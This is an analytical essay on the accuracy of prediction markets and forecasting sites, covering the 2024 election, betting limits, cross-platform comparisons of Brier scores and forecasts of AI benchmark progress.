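Polymarket, Manifold and the Metaculus median were almost equally accurate. Metaculus's weighted forecast was much more accurate than its median, although both combined predictions from people on the same site. That lead comes from one question and may be luck, but on these figures, the method of combining predictions affected accuracy more than whether people bet real or play money.

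### The French trader

Until early October 2024, Polymarket usually put Trump's chances about four points higher than Metaculus did. Then a French trader known as Théo began betting millions of dollars on Trump, and the gap grew to as much as 13 points. DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* reports that he had $42 million in bets across four accounts. At one point he held more than 20% of the contracts on a Trump victory, while the largest holder of Harris contracts had 7%.

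Alexander estimates that Polymarket's price would have been about 54% without Théo. If Théo had been ten times richer, he might have pushed it to 90%, and with half as much money, he might have pushed it only to 56%. Neither difference in his wealth would have changed Trump's chance of winning. This is the same problem as Cleo's inheritance in the earlier example, but in a market with billions of dollars in trades.

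Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets for the Win* (2024) argues instead that Théo was moving the price towards the truth. He made almost $50 million, and he had correctly bet that Trump would win the popular vote, which many observers thought unlikely. He had also commissioned private polls, the kind of research that a large stake should encourage.

But Alexander doubts that the private polls were much better than the public ones, and notes that many intelligent people had equally plausible arguments for a Harris victory. Another wealthy, confident bettor put $5 million on the wrong outcome. Most traders didn't agree with Théo about the popular vote either. Polymarket and Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, gave Trump about a 25% chance of winning it. FiveThirtyEight's model gave him about 30%, according to its designer, who now writes for FiftyPlusOne.

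### Fifty states, one polling error

A forecaster's results in different states are related, because if polls underestimate Trump in Pennsylvania, they probably underestimate him in Michigan too, for the same reasons. This weakens the evidence from individual states that supporters of prediction markets often cite. Tangle's *Lessons from the election you could bet on*, for example, counts seven out of eight key races in which the markets did better than the polls. Trump won all seven battleground states, so anyone who rated his chances a little higher everywhere would have looked better in all of them. The same lean towards Republicans would have looked bad in most of the close Senate races of 2022.

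*Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes a study by Chernov and colleagues which found that two factors, the state of the economy and campaign events such as debates, explained most of the variation in voters' preferences across states in 2024. Ignoring the links these factors create between states could make an estimate of a candidate's chance of winning wrong by more than 10 percentage points.

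A standard formula shows how much information this leaves. If one forecaster's lead over another has an average correlation of r between races, then n races are worth about

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. If r is 0.5, seven battleground states are worth 1.75 independent races, and all fifty states are worth 1.96. No number of extra states could take the total above two. In practice the safe states add even less, because every forecaster gives the right winner a chance close to 100%.

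### Do betting limits help or hurt?

A limit on bets could make prices more accurate by stopping one rich trader from moving them alone, or less accurate by stopping better-informed traders from correcting a mistake. PredictIt lets each trader put no more than $850 into a contract. Long after Joe Biden had won the 2020 election, its price still implied a 9% chance that Trump would be the next president. Betting the full $850 against this would have earned about $84 before PredictIt's high fees, so few people had much reason to make the bet.

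Two studies of the 2024 election seem to disagree about which effect is larger. *Prediction Markets?* (Clinton and Huang, 2025) examined more than 2,500 political markets on four exchanges during the last five weeks of the campaign. On election eve, 93% of PredictIt's markets were accurate, compared with 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's. A market counted as accurate if it predicted the outcome better than chance, which for a yes-or-no contract presumably means giving the actual outcome a probability above 50%.

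That measure treats a price of 51 and a price of 99 as equally good. The percentages also cover all the political markets each exchange had open, and the exchanges didn't list the same ones. An exchange that listed more safe contests would therefore look more accurate even if it forecast no better than the others.

Jack Such, who leads media relations for Kalshi, told DL News that markets should be judged on their calibration, and called Kalshi "almost perfectly accurate" by that measure. He is right that even a well-calibrated market should be on the wrong side fairly often, but calibration alone doesn't make a forecast informative. Kalshi's calibration is also imperfect. In *Makers or Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied over 300,000 Kalshi contracts and found a clear favourite–longshot bias, in which cheap contracts pay out less often than their prices imply.

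Clinton replied that accuracy wasn't the main point. Identical contracts had different prices on different exchanges, and their daily price changes were largely unrelated, which suggests traders were reacting to each other more than to political news. In 58% of Polymarket's national presidential markets, a rise one day tended to reverse the next. Thin trading may explain some of this. Free Systems' *Building the truth machine* reports that for most political contracts, the gap between what buyers offer and what sellers ask is more than 20% of the price. If the last trade is at the seller's price on Monday and the buyer's on Tuesday, the recorded price falls even if nobody's opinion has changed.

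Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, reached a different result about betting limits. They calculated a Brier score for each forecaster on each day from 7 October to 5 November 2024 and averaged the scores.

| Forecaster | Presidency, national | Seven battleground states | 19 Senate races | 24 House districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
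| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.090 | 0.229 (16 districts) |
| Betfair, a betting exchange | 0.176 | 0.191 | | |
| UK bookmakers | 0.179 | 0.195 | | |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
| PredictIt | 0.219 | | | |
| Silver's model | 0.241 | | | |
| The Economist's model | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.108 | |
| FiveThirtyEight's model | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.094 | 0.192 |

The uncapped markets all did better than PredictIt in the national race, and PredictIt did better than the models. But with a single outcome, these scores mostly reflect how much each forecaster favoured Trump. Polymarket's average price for him was 59.5, and (1 − 0.595)² is 0.164, almost exactly its score. A forecaster who gave him a 90% chance every day, without evidence, would have scored 0.01.

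A test of whether the models could have made money against Kalshi has the same problem. Each day, an imaginary trader bought a contract on the candidate whose chances a model put higher than Kalshi's price implied. In the national race, the trader lost between 92 cents and $1 for every dollar staked. Nearly all of that loss came from betting on Harris day after day in the same election, so the result isn't decisive.

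The studies differ in period, contracts and measure, so they don't really contradict each other. Clinton and Huang counted how often the markets favoured the eventual outcome on election eve, across whatever contracts each exchange had listed. Crane and Strumpf averaged squared errors over a month and compared forecasters on mostly the same contests. If one exchange priced Trump at 53 and another at 60, both would count as accurate under the first method, but the exchange at 60 would score better under the second.

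Comparing the same contests is the better way to study betting limits, but it still provides little evidence. PredictIt's average price for Trump was 53, close to the 54% that Alexander thinks Polymarket would have shown without Théo, so the limit may have mattered mainly by keeping one trader out. On the same days, PredictIt scored 0.193 and Kalshi 0.182 for the presidential vote in Georgia and Wisconsin, both of which Trump won. The gap almost disappeared for the Senate races in Arizona and Ohio, where PredictIt scored 0.119 and Kalshi 0.117. Each party won one of those races, so favouring Republicans did not guarantee a better score.

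PredictIt was also less accurate than Polymarket in 2022, although that year it overestimated Republicans' chances instead of underestimating them. This is slight evidence that low betting limits reduce accuracy, but two equally good exchanges would finish in the same order in both elections half the time. PredictIt's fees could also be responsible.

The House races suggest that uncapped bets don't improve accuracy much when hardly anyone is betting. Kalshi opened its 24 district contracts only six days before the vote, and together they attracted $236,000, compared with $10.1 million for its Senate contracts. FiveThirtyEight's model was clearly more accurate than the district contracts. The November 2026 midterms will provide a better test. ACDC's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) counted 7,466 markets on House and Senate races across Kalshi and Polymarket by 10 August, compared with 463 in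 2024, and people had already spent $133 million on them.

### Who sets the price?

Kalshi's traders were not representative of the electorate, as about 86% were men and half were under 30. Researchers on the Iowa markets proposed in 1992 that such a mismatch needn't matter, because a few active, unbiased traders set the price while most of the others make familiar mistakes. Crane and Strumpf tested this idea with anonymous records of Kalshi's election trades, grouping people by how often they traded. They then compared traders from postal areas where more than 75% of voters chose Trump with those from areas where fewer than 25% did.

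| Number of trades | Share of traders | Share of money traded | Money on Republicans, from strongly Republican areas | Money on Republicans, from strongly Democratic areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | 46.5% | 15.1% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | 75.7% | 38.6% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | 51.2% | 44.2% |
| More than 100 | 5.3% | 93.3% | 61.9% | 64.3% |

People who traded only once tended to follow their area's politics, while the heaviest traders didn't. On the two main presidential contracts, the single-trade users paid prices that implied a 44% chance of winning, but only 27.5% of their bets won. Politics can't fully explain these poor results, because even single-trade users in strongly Republican areas put slightly more money on Democrats. They may have liked the larger payout on the less likely candidate.

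The heavy traders may appear neutral partly because about four-fifths of their trading came from people who held substantial positions on both sides of the presidential contracts. Such traders can profit from small price differences without a view on who will win. Among heavy traders who mostly bet on one side, money from strongly Republican areas was still about 20 percentage points more likely to go to Republicans than money from strongly Democratic areas.

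The traders who made most of the trades on Kalshi may not have set its prices. Kalshi's prices stayed close to Polymarket's, and Crane and Strumpf acknowledge that they can't tell which exchange's traders moved first. Someone who only kept the two prices in line could trade heavily on Kalshi without adding any information about the election. Kalshi supplied the trading records, and it benefits from a finding that its prices are unbiased. Other researchers can check the accuracy scores against published prices, but they would need Kalshi's help to check the results about its traders.

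If heavy traders correct other people's biases, a betting limit should make this harder. Crane and Strumpf looked for signs of this in PredictIt's 2016 presidential market, which gave Trump a 22% chance the day before he won. Registered Republicans put 58% of their contracts on Trump and registered Democrats 36%. But traders who had donated to Clinton's campaign were more likely to buy Trump contracts than similar traders who hadn't, perhaps to insure themselves against a Trump win. The sample includes only 61 Republicans and 178 Democrats, and it can't show how the limit affected the price. Zitzewitz studies that in a separate 2026 working paper.

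## Matched questions on today's platforms

A presidential election gives only one outcome to compare forecasts on, but Kalshi, Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus have also resolved hundreds of thousands of questions on other subjects. That should be enough to show whether real money helps if the sites asked the same questions, but they rarely do. A site's average score also depends heavily on which questions it asks and when the price is taken. *Empirical calibration of Polymarket* reports a Brier score of 0.025 for prices one day before markets closed. For Polymarket questions that other platforms had also asked, the score is 0.165 using the price halfway through each market.

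### Linking the same question across sites

A developer known as wasabipesto made the largest attempt to find the overlap. *Calibration City* describes the developer's website of the same name, which launched in January 2024 and plotted calibration for more than 130,000 markets on the four platforms. People often cited the site's charts as proof that markets were accurate, or that their favourite platform was the best.

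One of the charts could mislead people even about calibration, because it used each market's average price over its whole life. *look at this calibration s-curve from calibration.city*, an online discussion of the chart, gives the example of a coin toss. The price is 50% before the toss and either 100% or 0% afterwards. It averages 75% whenever the coin lands heads, so events with an average price of 75% always happen. The market looks underconfident even though its price was right both before and after the toss. With midpoint prices instead, Manifold was almost perfectly calibrated, Kalshi was if anything overconfident, and Metaculus still looked underconfident.

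In 2025 wasabipesto launched Brier.fyi, which compares different platforms' markets on the same event. According to the project's documentation, *Project Themis* (wasabipesto, 2023), wasabipesto starts with a market that looks interesting, searches the other platforms for equivalents, and chooses one from each. Two markets are similar enough to match if the differences in their rules would change the probability by 1% or less. For markets that last more than six months, closing dates a day apart are usually acceptable. The original plan was for GPT-4, a language model, to do most of the matching, but wasabipesto ended up doing it by hand.

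The plan was to score the markets with a relative Brier score, which rewards a market for being right earlier than its counterparts. Suppose two markets on an event that happens both run for 100 days, starting at 50% and ending at 80%. One moves to 80% after 20 days and the other after 60. Their average daily Brier scores are 0.082 and 0.166, so the first market does much better, although comparing only the final prices would show no difference.

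By the time of the 2025 results, wasabipesto had linked 931 markets. Kalshi had the best overall score, but only by a few per cent. Kalshi and Polymarket did well on sports, while Metaculus, where nobody bets, was the best on scientific topics. A month before closing, 62% of markets were within 30 percentage points of the correct answer. wasabipesto equates this with a Brier score of 0.09, which is the score of a forecast exactly 30 points off, not the average for all the markets.

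Favouritism is an unlikely explanation for Kalshi's lead, because wasabipesto mostly uses Manifold and Metaculus, and the project's main funder was Manifold's co-founder Austin Chen, who had donated $5,100. Manifold ranked low, and Chen commented that he was "slightly peeved" about this.

A July 2026 report by Servan-Schreiber, *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, gives more recent figures from Brier.fyi. They cover 259 Polymarket markets and 183 Kalshi markets that had close counterparts elsewhere. The numbers of markets by topic are approximate, because the report gives them as percentages.

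| Topic | Polymarket markets | Polymarket Brier score | Kalshi markets | Kalshi Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections and geopolitics | 158 | 0.163 | 90 | 0.161 |
| Economy | 18 | 0.125 | 13 | 0.073 |
| Sports | 28 | 0.252 | 22 | 0.336 |
| Science, technology and health | 28 | 0.103 | 37 | 0.192 |
| Other | 26 | 0.173 | 22 | 0.300 |
| All | 259 | 0.165 | 183 | 0.199 |

Polymarket seems far ahead on science, technology and health, the category closest to AI, but the two exchanges' scores come partly from different questions. Each Polymarket market only had to match a question on some other platform, which might have been Metaculus or Manifold.

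Even on the same question, two exchanges' midpoint prices can come from very different dates. For a November election, a market opened in January reaches its midpoint in early June, while one opened in October reaches it in mid-October, when forecasting is much easier. The relative scores are a better guide to which platform is more accurate.

A few surprises can also change an average over so few markets. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) describes Kalshi's early weekly questions on Covid, which attracted about $8,000 each. One, on whether German cases would exceed 35,000 in a week in December 2021, traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit and resolved "yes". A miss like that has a Brier score of 0.94, which alone adds 0.025 to an average over 37 markets.

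### Hypermind's claim of parity

Servan-Schreiber used these figures to argue that Hypermind, his play-money exchange, is as accurate as the two big real-money ones. Everyone on Hypermind starts with the same amount of play money. Unlike on NewsFutures, nobody gets a refill, so bad forecasters permanently lose their influence. The best traders share a few thousand euros a year in proportion to their profits. Those prizes have totaled €72,000 since 2014, or about €63 for each of the 1,141 markets in the report.

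Hypermind's Brier score was 0.119, better than those of the real-money exchanges Polymarket (0.165) and Kalshi (0.199). But 70% of Hypermind's markets were about elections and geopolitics and only 3% were about sport, the topic on which the other two scored worst. Servan-Schreiber therefore recalculated the exchanges' averages as if they had Hypermind's mix of topics, which improved Polymarket's score to 0.155 and Kalshi's to 0.151. He concludes cautiously that all three are "in the same ballpark", though the report's title and final lines make the stronger claim that Hypermind is just as accurate.

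The adjustment corrects for each topic's share of the questions but not for how hard the questions within a topic were. A question about a close election and one about a safe seat both count as politics. The adjustment also puts a lot of weight on a few markets. Economic questions make up a fifth of Hypermind's mix, so Kalshi's 13 linked economic markets determine a fifth of its adjusted score. If Kalshi had scored the same as Polymarket on those markets, its adjusted score would have been 0.162 instead of 0.151.

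Another problem is that Servan-Schreiber scored each answer to a question with several possible answers as a separate yes-or-no question. Such questions were 39% of Hypermind's markets. Someone who knows nothing about a five-way race and gives each candidate 20% gets one squared error of 0.64 and four of 0.04, for an average of 0.16, while someone equally ignorant about a yes-or-no question answers 50% and gets 0.25.

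Splitting up many-way questions therefore makes Hypermind's average look better, but probably not by much. Hypermind scored 0.125 on the one-sided scale over the whole history of its two-outcome markets alone, still better than both adjusted scores. The other exchanges' averages probably benefit too, because wasabipesto also splits up multiple-choice markets.

Servan-Schreiber takes the results of Hypermind's yes-or-no markets as a sign that its questions were contested. Of these markets, 62% resolved "no", so someone who was certain of "no" every time would have scored worse than someone who always said 50%. But the same would be true of any set in which more than a quarter of the answers were "yes", even if every answer was obvious in advance. The test shows only that forecasters couldn't have scored well by always betting that nothing would happen.

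He also compared calibration at the midpoint, measured as the average gap between price and frequency in bins five percentage points wide.

| Platform | Outcomes scored | Average gap, weighted by number in each bin | Average gap, all bins equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | 3,371 | 1.8 points | 2.5 points |
| Polymarket | 9,222 | 2.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Kalshi | 347,373 | 1.6 points | 1.5 points |

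Kalshi's weighted figure depends mostly on a single bin. About 88% of its markets had a midpoint price between 45% and 50%, because so many were short, repetitive contracts with nearly even odds. Without that bin, Kalshi's average gap is only 0.7 points.

Sampling error alone could explain Hypermind's gap, but the gaps for Kalshi and Polymarket are too large for that explanation, given how many markets they have. This doesn't show that Hypermind is better calibrated, because fairly large errors could go unnoticed in so little data. Its bin for prices between 45% and 50% contains 82 outcomes, so chance alone would typically move the observed frequency by five or six points.

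Servan-Schreiber isn't a neutral judge of his own exchange, but he published its price records, so others can check his calculations. Hypermind's best traders win cash, so it doesn't test how well people forecast without a financial reward. Based on his report, traders probably don't need to risk their own money to forecast politics well. Either kind of market could still have an advantage of 0.02 or 0.03 Brier points, which would be large compared with the differences in most earlier studies.

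### Two sites without real money

A Metaculus employee compared the site's forecasts with Manifold's on 64 yes-or-no questions. A bot had copied the questions from Metaculus to Manifold, so the wording matched, and the comparison covered only the period when both versions were open. Forecasters on both sites could make bad forecasts without losing real money. The time-averaged Brier score was 0.084 for Metaculus and 0.107 for Manifold, and Metaculus scored better on 48 of the 64 questions.

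This gap of 0.023 is about four times its standard error if the questions are treated as independent. Many were related, because the bot's operator had chosen topics of interest at the time, especially the war in Ukraine. Even if the 64 questions were only as informative as 16 independent ones, the gap would be about twice its standard error. Even allowing for the employee's possible bias, Metaculus was probably more accurate on these questions.

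Metaculus may not have been more accurate than Manifold in general. The questions all came from Metaculus, so they suited its users' interests, and far more people forecast them there. A Manifold user who read the results said some of the Manifold copies probably had fewer than ten trades and were obviously mispriced. Anyone on Manifold could have looked up the Metaculus forecast and profited by trading towards it, but too few people did. A larger reward or a larger crowd might have led someone to do so.

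An undergraduate who set out to compare Manifold with Polymarket also had trouble with neglected markets. The student described the method on a Manifold page where people could bet on the thesis's result. The plan was to collect at least 150 pairs of markets with identical rules, take both prices a week before resolution, and compare log scores. The student posted an early chart of about 100 pairs but had not announced a result by September 2025.

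Some of the largest disagreements on that chart arose because the student had mistakenly paired a market on the US central bank's November 2024 meeting with one on its November 2023 meeting. Most of the rest came from Manifold markets that people had forgotten about, such as one on how many of SpaceX's Starship launches would reach space in 2024. If forgotten markets account for most of Manifold's lower accuracy, its busy markets could be about as accurate as Polymarket's. Readers could then avoid much of the problem by checking how many people had traded recently.

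### The same price can mean different things

Servan-Schreiber compared calibration across all of each exchange's markets, and so assumed that calibration depends much more on the platform than on its questions. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analyzed 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025 and found large differences in calibration between topics on the same exchange.

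Le calculated the power to which the odds implied by a price should be raised to match what happened, which is called the slope. A slope of 1 means that prices are right on average, as long as they don't also lean towards "yes" or "no". A slope above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%, and one below 1 means that they are too extreme. For example, a price of 70 implies odds of 7 to 3. Le found a slope of 1.83 for political contracts about a week before resolution, which makes the true chance at that price about 83%. The slope for weather contracts in their last hour was 0.69, which makes it 64%.

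| Kalshi topic | Last hour | 24–48 hours before | 1 week–1 month before | Over a month before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

Prices more than a month ahead were too close to 50% in every topic except entertainment. Political prices were too close to 50% on Polymarket as well, with an average slope of 1.45, compared with 1.06 for both sports and crypto.

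The 2024 presidential election probably accounts for some of the political result. These slopes give more weight to contracts with more trading, and that election was traded very heavily. If an exchange prices the eventual winner at 60 for weeks, its prices look too close to 50 afterwards, even if 60% was the right probability. Polymarket's similar result isn't independent confirmation, because its traders bet on the same election. But Le found the pattern in most types of political contract, including those on governors and the mayor of New York. Politics also still stood out after an adjustment for related contracts, though roughly half of the variation between slopes was noise.

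Politics had the worst calibration of Le's six topics but the best accuracy, with a Brier score of 0.119, because its prices separated the events that happened from those that didn't unusually well. In the Brier.fyi data, Kalshi's score for elections and geopolitics was 0.161. Two reasonable ways of scoring Kalshi on roughly the same topic therefore differ by 0.042, which is more than Hypermind's lead over Kalshi.

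Prices weren't more accurate for larger trades. In Kalshi's political markets, the slope was 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100. Trade size made little difference in the other five topics, and the political pattern wasn't reliable on Polymarket. Trades of any size happen near the market price, so this can't show that large stakes make people forecast worse. But it doesn't support the idea that prices are most trustworthy when trades are largest.

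Le's topics don't include science or technology, and questions on technology launches fall into a large "other" group. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* breaks play-money results down more finely. For each topic, it calculates how much better Manifold's Brier score was than the score from always forecasting the topic's overall frequency of "yes".

| Manifold topic | Markets | Improvement 3 days after opening | Improvement at midpoint | Improvement 3 days before resolution |
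|---|---|---|---|---|
| US politics | 6,146 | 25% | 38% | 67% |
| Science | 1,291 | 21% | 37% | 64% |
| AI | 4,215 | 17% | 31% | 64% |
| Technical AI timelines | 962 | 16% | 30% | 63% |
| Sports | 3,412 | 17% | 29% | 52% |

Manifold's AI markets started out less informative than its political ones but were almost as informative by the end. These figures are provisional because readers found that the author had biased the sample by leaving out markets that lasted less than a week. If a question asked whether something would happen that year and it happened on the second day, the market resolved "yes" and was excluded. Too many of the remaining markets therefore resolved "no", which may partly explain why early prices looked about eight points too high. The author decided to withdraw the post while trying to fix this.

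### How large a gap remains

The best available estimate of the real-money advantage on matched questions is Kalshi's lead of a few per cent on Brier.fyi. If that is a percentage of a typical Brier score of about 0.16, the lead is roughly 0.005. On the same assumptions as the earlier example with 340 questions, a gap of 0.005 would need about 670 independent questions to reach twice its standard error. The 931 linked markets cover at most 465 different questions, since each question has at least two markets. Not all of those questions were on Kalshi, so its lead could easily be luck.

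Platforms with the same kind of stake can differ by more than this. Metaculus was ahead of Manifold by 0.023, and neither uses real money. Polymarket and Kalshi both use real money, but Crane and Strumpf found that Polymarket had a better score in each of the seven battleground states in 2024, by between 0.006 and 0.031, though the seven results were closely related. Manifold's low rank suggests that the average play-money market is less accurate than a real-money one, but Metaculus did well without any betting, so the lack of money is unlikely to be the only reason for Manifold's rank.

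The platforms also differ in how they set prices and decide outcomes. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026) lists these arrangements for ten exchanges. A committee reviews outcomes on Kalshi, while Polymarket gives people two hours to challenge a proposed ruling before it stands. In early 2025, Polymarket's price implied a 10% chance that Donald Trump would create a national Bitcoin reserve in his first 100 days, while most Manifold traders thought he had already done so. One Manifold user attributed the gap to manipulation of Polymarket's rulings, and the undergraduate left such cases out. Leaving them out makes the comparison of forecasting skill fairer but hides a risk for anyone who relies on Polymarket's prices.

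Even the division between real and play money is not exact, because some Manifold users had cash at stake during the site's cash scheme, which began in September 2024 according to *Manifold (prediction market)*.

The amount of trading matters too, at least for longer questions. Asterisk's analysis covered 5,703 resolved markets on Kalshi and Polymarket that its author, a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, judged potentially useful. Markets with more trading were more accurate if they lasted at least 90 days, but trading and accuracy were not significantly related in shorter ones. On Manifold, accuracy improved mainly with the first 1,000 units of trading and stopped improving after about 10,000. A busy play-money market may therefore be a better guide than a real-money market that hardly anyone trades.

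## Forecasts of AI benchmark results

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems for AI systems. Developers publish their scores on well-known benchmarks, so a question about next year's best score usually gets a clear answer. People have forecast these scores for cash prizes, hourly pay, points and play money, but hardly ever with their own money at risk. That makes it hard to measure directly how risking money affects accuracy, but it is easier to check whether forecasters with different rewards made the same mistakes.

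### Prizes for predicting MATH and MMLU

In August 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's research group started a contest on Hypermind to forecast the best benchmark scores AI systems would reach by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, spread over the four years, according to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). Entrants gave probabilities for the whole range of possible scores. Such contests typically pay forecasters under a proper scoring rule, so entrants had little reason to exaggerate, and they did not risk their own money.

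| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from high school to professional level | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher than forecast |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Classifying images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | Somewhat lower than forecast |

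The MATH and MMLU results were both far out in the tails of the forecasts. Google published the MATH result on 30 June, the last day that counted. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the 12.7% forecast would have been too high instead of far too low. The forecasters still misjudged the pace, because they expected a score of just over 50% in 2025 and Google reached that level three years earlier.

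Hypermind's software was partly to blame, because it limited how uncertain some forecasts could be. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who published his entries, thought there was a 40% chance that, without this limit, his MMLU range would have included the result. But he was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record and a particular interest in AI. They earned a high hourly rate and used software without the limit. They gave only about a 25% chance that the best MATH score in 2026 would exceed the one Google reached in 2022. Forecasters paid by the hour made the same error as those competing for prizes. Steinhardt suspects that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse, but few had recorded predictions that could confirm this.

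One reader pointed out a precedent for such a jump. The best score on LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's release. Forecasters who had looked for similar cases might have assigned more probability to high scores.

The contest's second year allows a comparison between forecasting for cash and forecasting for points. By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Hypermind's forecasters, who competed for cash prizes and could update until mid-August 2022, predicted a range that included the MATH result but gave almost no chance to an MMLU score that high. On Metaculus, where people forecast for points, both results fell comfortably within the crowd's predictions from July 2022. Hypermind was no more accurate despite its cash prizes and an extra month of information. However, two questions are too few to establish much,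 and the platforms also differed in their forecasters and software.

### Superforecasters and experts in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

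By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results.

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
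| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated the AI benchmark results, but the experts' probabilities were two to four times as high as the superforecasters'. The tournament offered both groups the same kind of reward, so the gap is more likely due to knowledge of the subject than to a difference in rewards. Across all the resolved questions, however, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate.

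The same tournament also produced large errors in the opposite direction. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Participants were therefore too cautious about AI and too hopeful about climate technology, and no general effect of the tournament's rewards can explain both errors.

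Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of the group's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. These comparisons cover all 38 questions, many of them about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, so they don't show that extending a trend works well for AI benchmarks.

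### Were Metaculus's AI forecasts close to chance?

A 2023 analysis of Metaculus's "artificial intelligence" category reported a Brier score of 0.237. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so the analysis concluded that the site's forecasts on AI were close to random. Metaculus replied that the category contained only a small share of its AI questions. On all 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, its Community Prediction scored 0.207.

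Metaculus also disputed that a score of 0.207 was close to chance. Even someone who knew the exact probability of every event would average a worse score on questions where that probability is between 30% and 70%. The score is best judged against what good and useless forecasts would get on the same questions.

Suppose that a site answers each of 64 questions with either 25% or 75%, equally often, and that half of the questions resolve "yes".

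| If the forecasts are | Expected Brier score | Standard error over 64 independent questions |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly calibrated | 0.188 | 0.027 |
| Unrelated to what happens | 0.313 | 0.031 |

A score of 0.207 is less than one standard error from the first figure and more than three from the second. Metaculus ran a similar simulation with its real forecasts and found that perfectly calibrated forecasts would score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. Metaculus is right that random guessing would be very unlikely to do this well, provided the questions are independent. If they were only as informative as 16 independent questions, 0.207 would be only 1.7 standard errors from the second figure.

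The critics still have a point, because always answering 50% is an easy standard to beat. About 37% of the yes-or-no questions in the smaller category resolved "yes". Answering 37% every time would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the crowd's 0.237. Nobody could have known that percentage in advance, but the comparison shows that the crowd's forecasts in that category did little to separate the events that happened from those that didn't.

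Metaculus's weighted forecast, which gives more weight to people with good records and pushes the result away from 50%, scored 0.182 on the 64 questions and 0.168 on the smaller set. The rewards were the same and the answers came from the same site, so the method of combining forecasts again made a clear difference.

For 88 AI questions with a numerical answer, Metaculus used a score that averages the Brier scores of every possible question of the form "will the answer be below x?" The crowd scored 0.096, the weighted forecast 0.103, and a baseline that treated all values in the permitted range as equally likely scored 0.172. That baseline depends on the range the question writer chose, and it is easy to beat if the range includes many absurd values. This may be part of why the forecasts look more successful here than on the yes-or-no questions.

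Prize money didn't obviously improve Metaculus's record. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned 111 questions on AI progress in 2019 and offered prizes for forecasting them. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyses the 69 that had resolved. The weighted forecast beat a forecast spread evenly over each question's range about 70% of the time. Its average log score relative to that even spread was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site.

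Even with prizes, these forecasts fell short of Metaculus's usual standard. The prizes may still have helped, since nobody knows how the same people would have done without them, and the questions may have been unusually hard. Hypermind ran the same questions, so a useful comparison of the two platforms was possible, but Prieto scored only Metaculus.

Prieto found no overall lean towards faster or slower progress across the 69 questions, because errors on different kinds of question cancelled out. Forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. He doubts that the last two are very informative about AI. Most of the supercomputers in one set of questions run scientific simulations, for example, and the number of new papers depends on when conferences have their deadlines.

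### What forecasters expected of 2025 and 2026

AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress to the public, surveyed 421 people around the end of 2024 about their forecasts for AI in 2025. It recruited most of them through its newsletter and social media, and ranked them on a public leaderboard. Half expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group was inclined to expect fast progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the results.

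| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score when the survey closed | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research tasks, where 1 is a human expert's result | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
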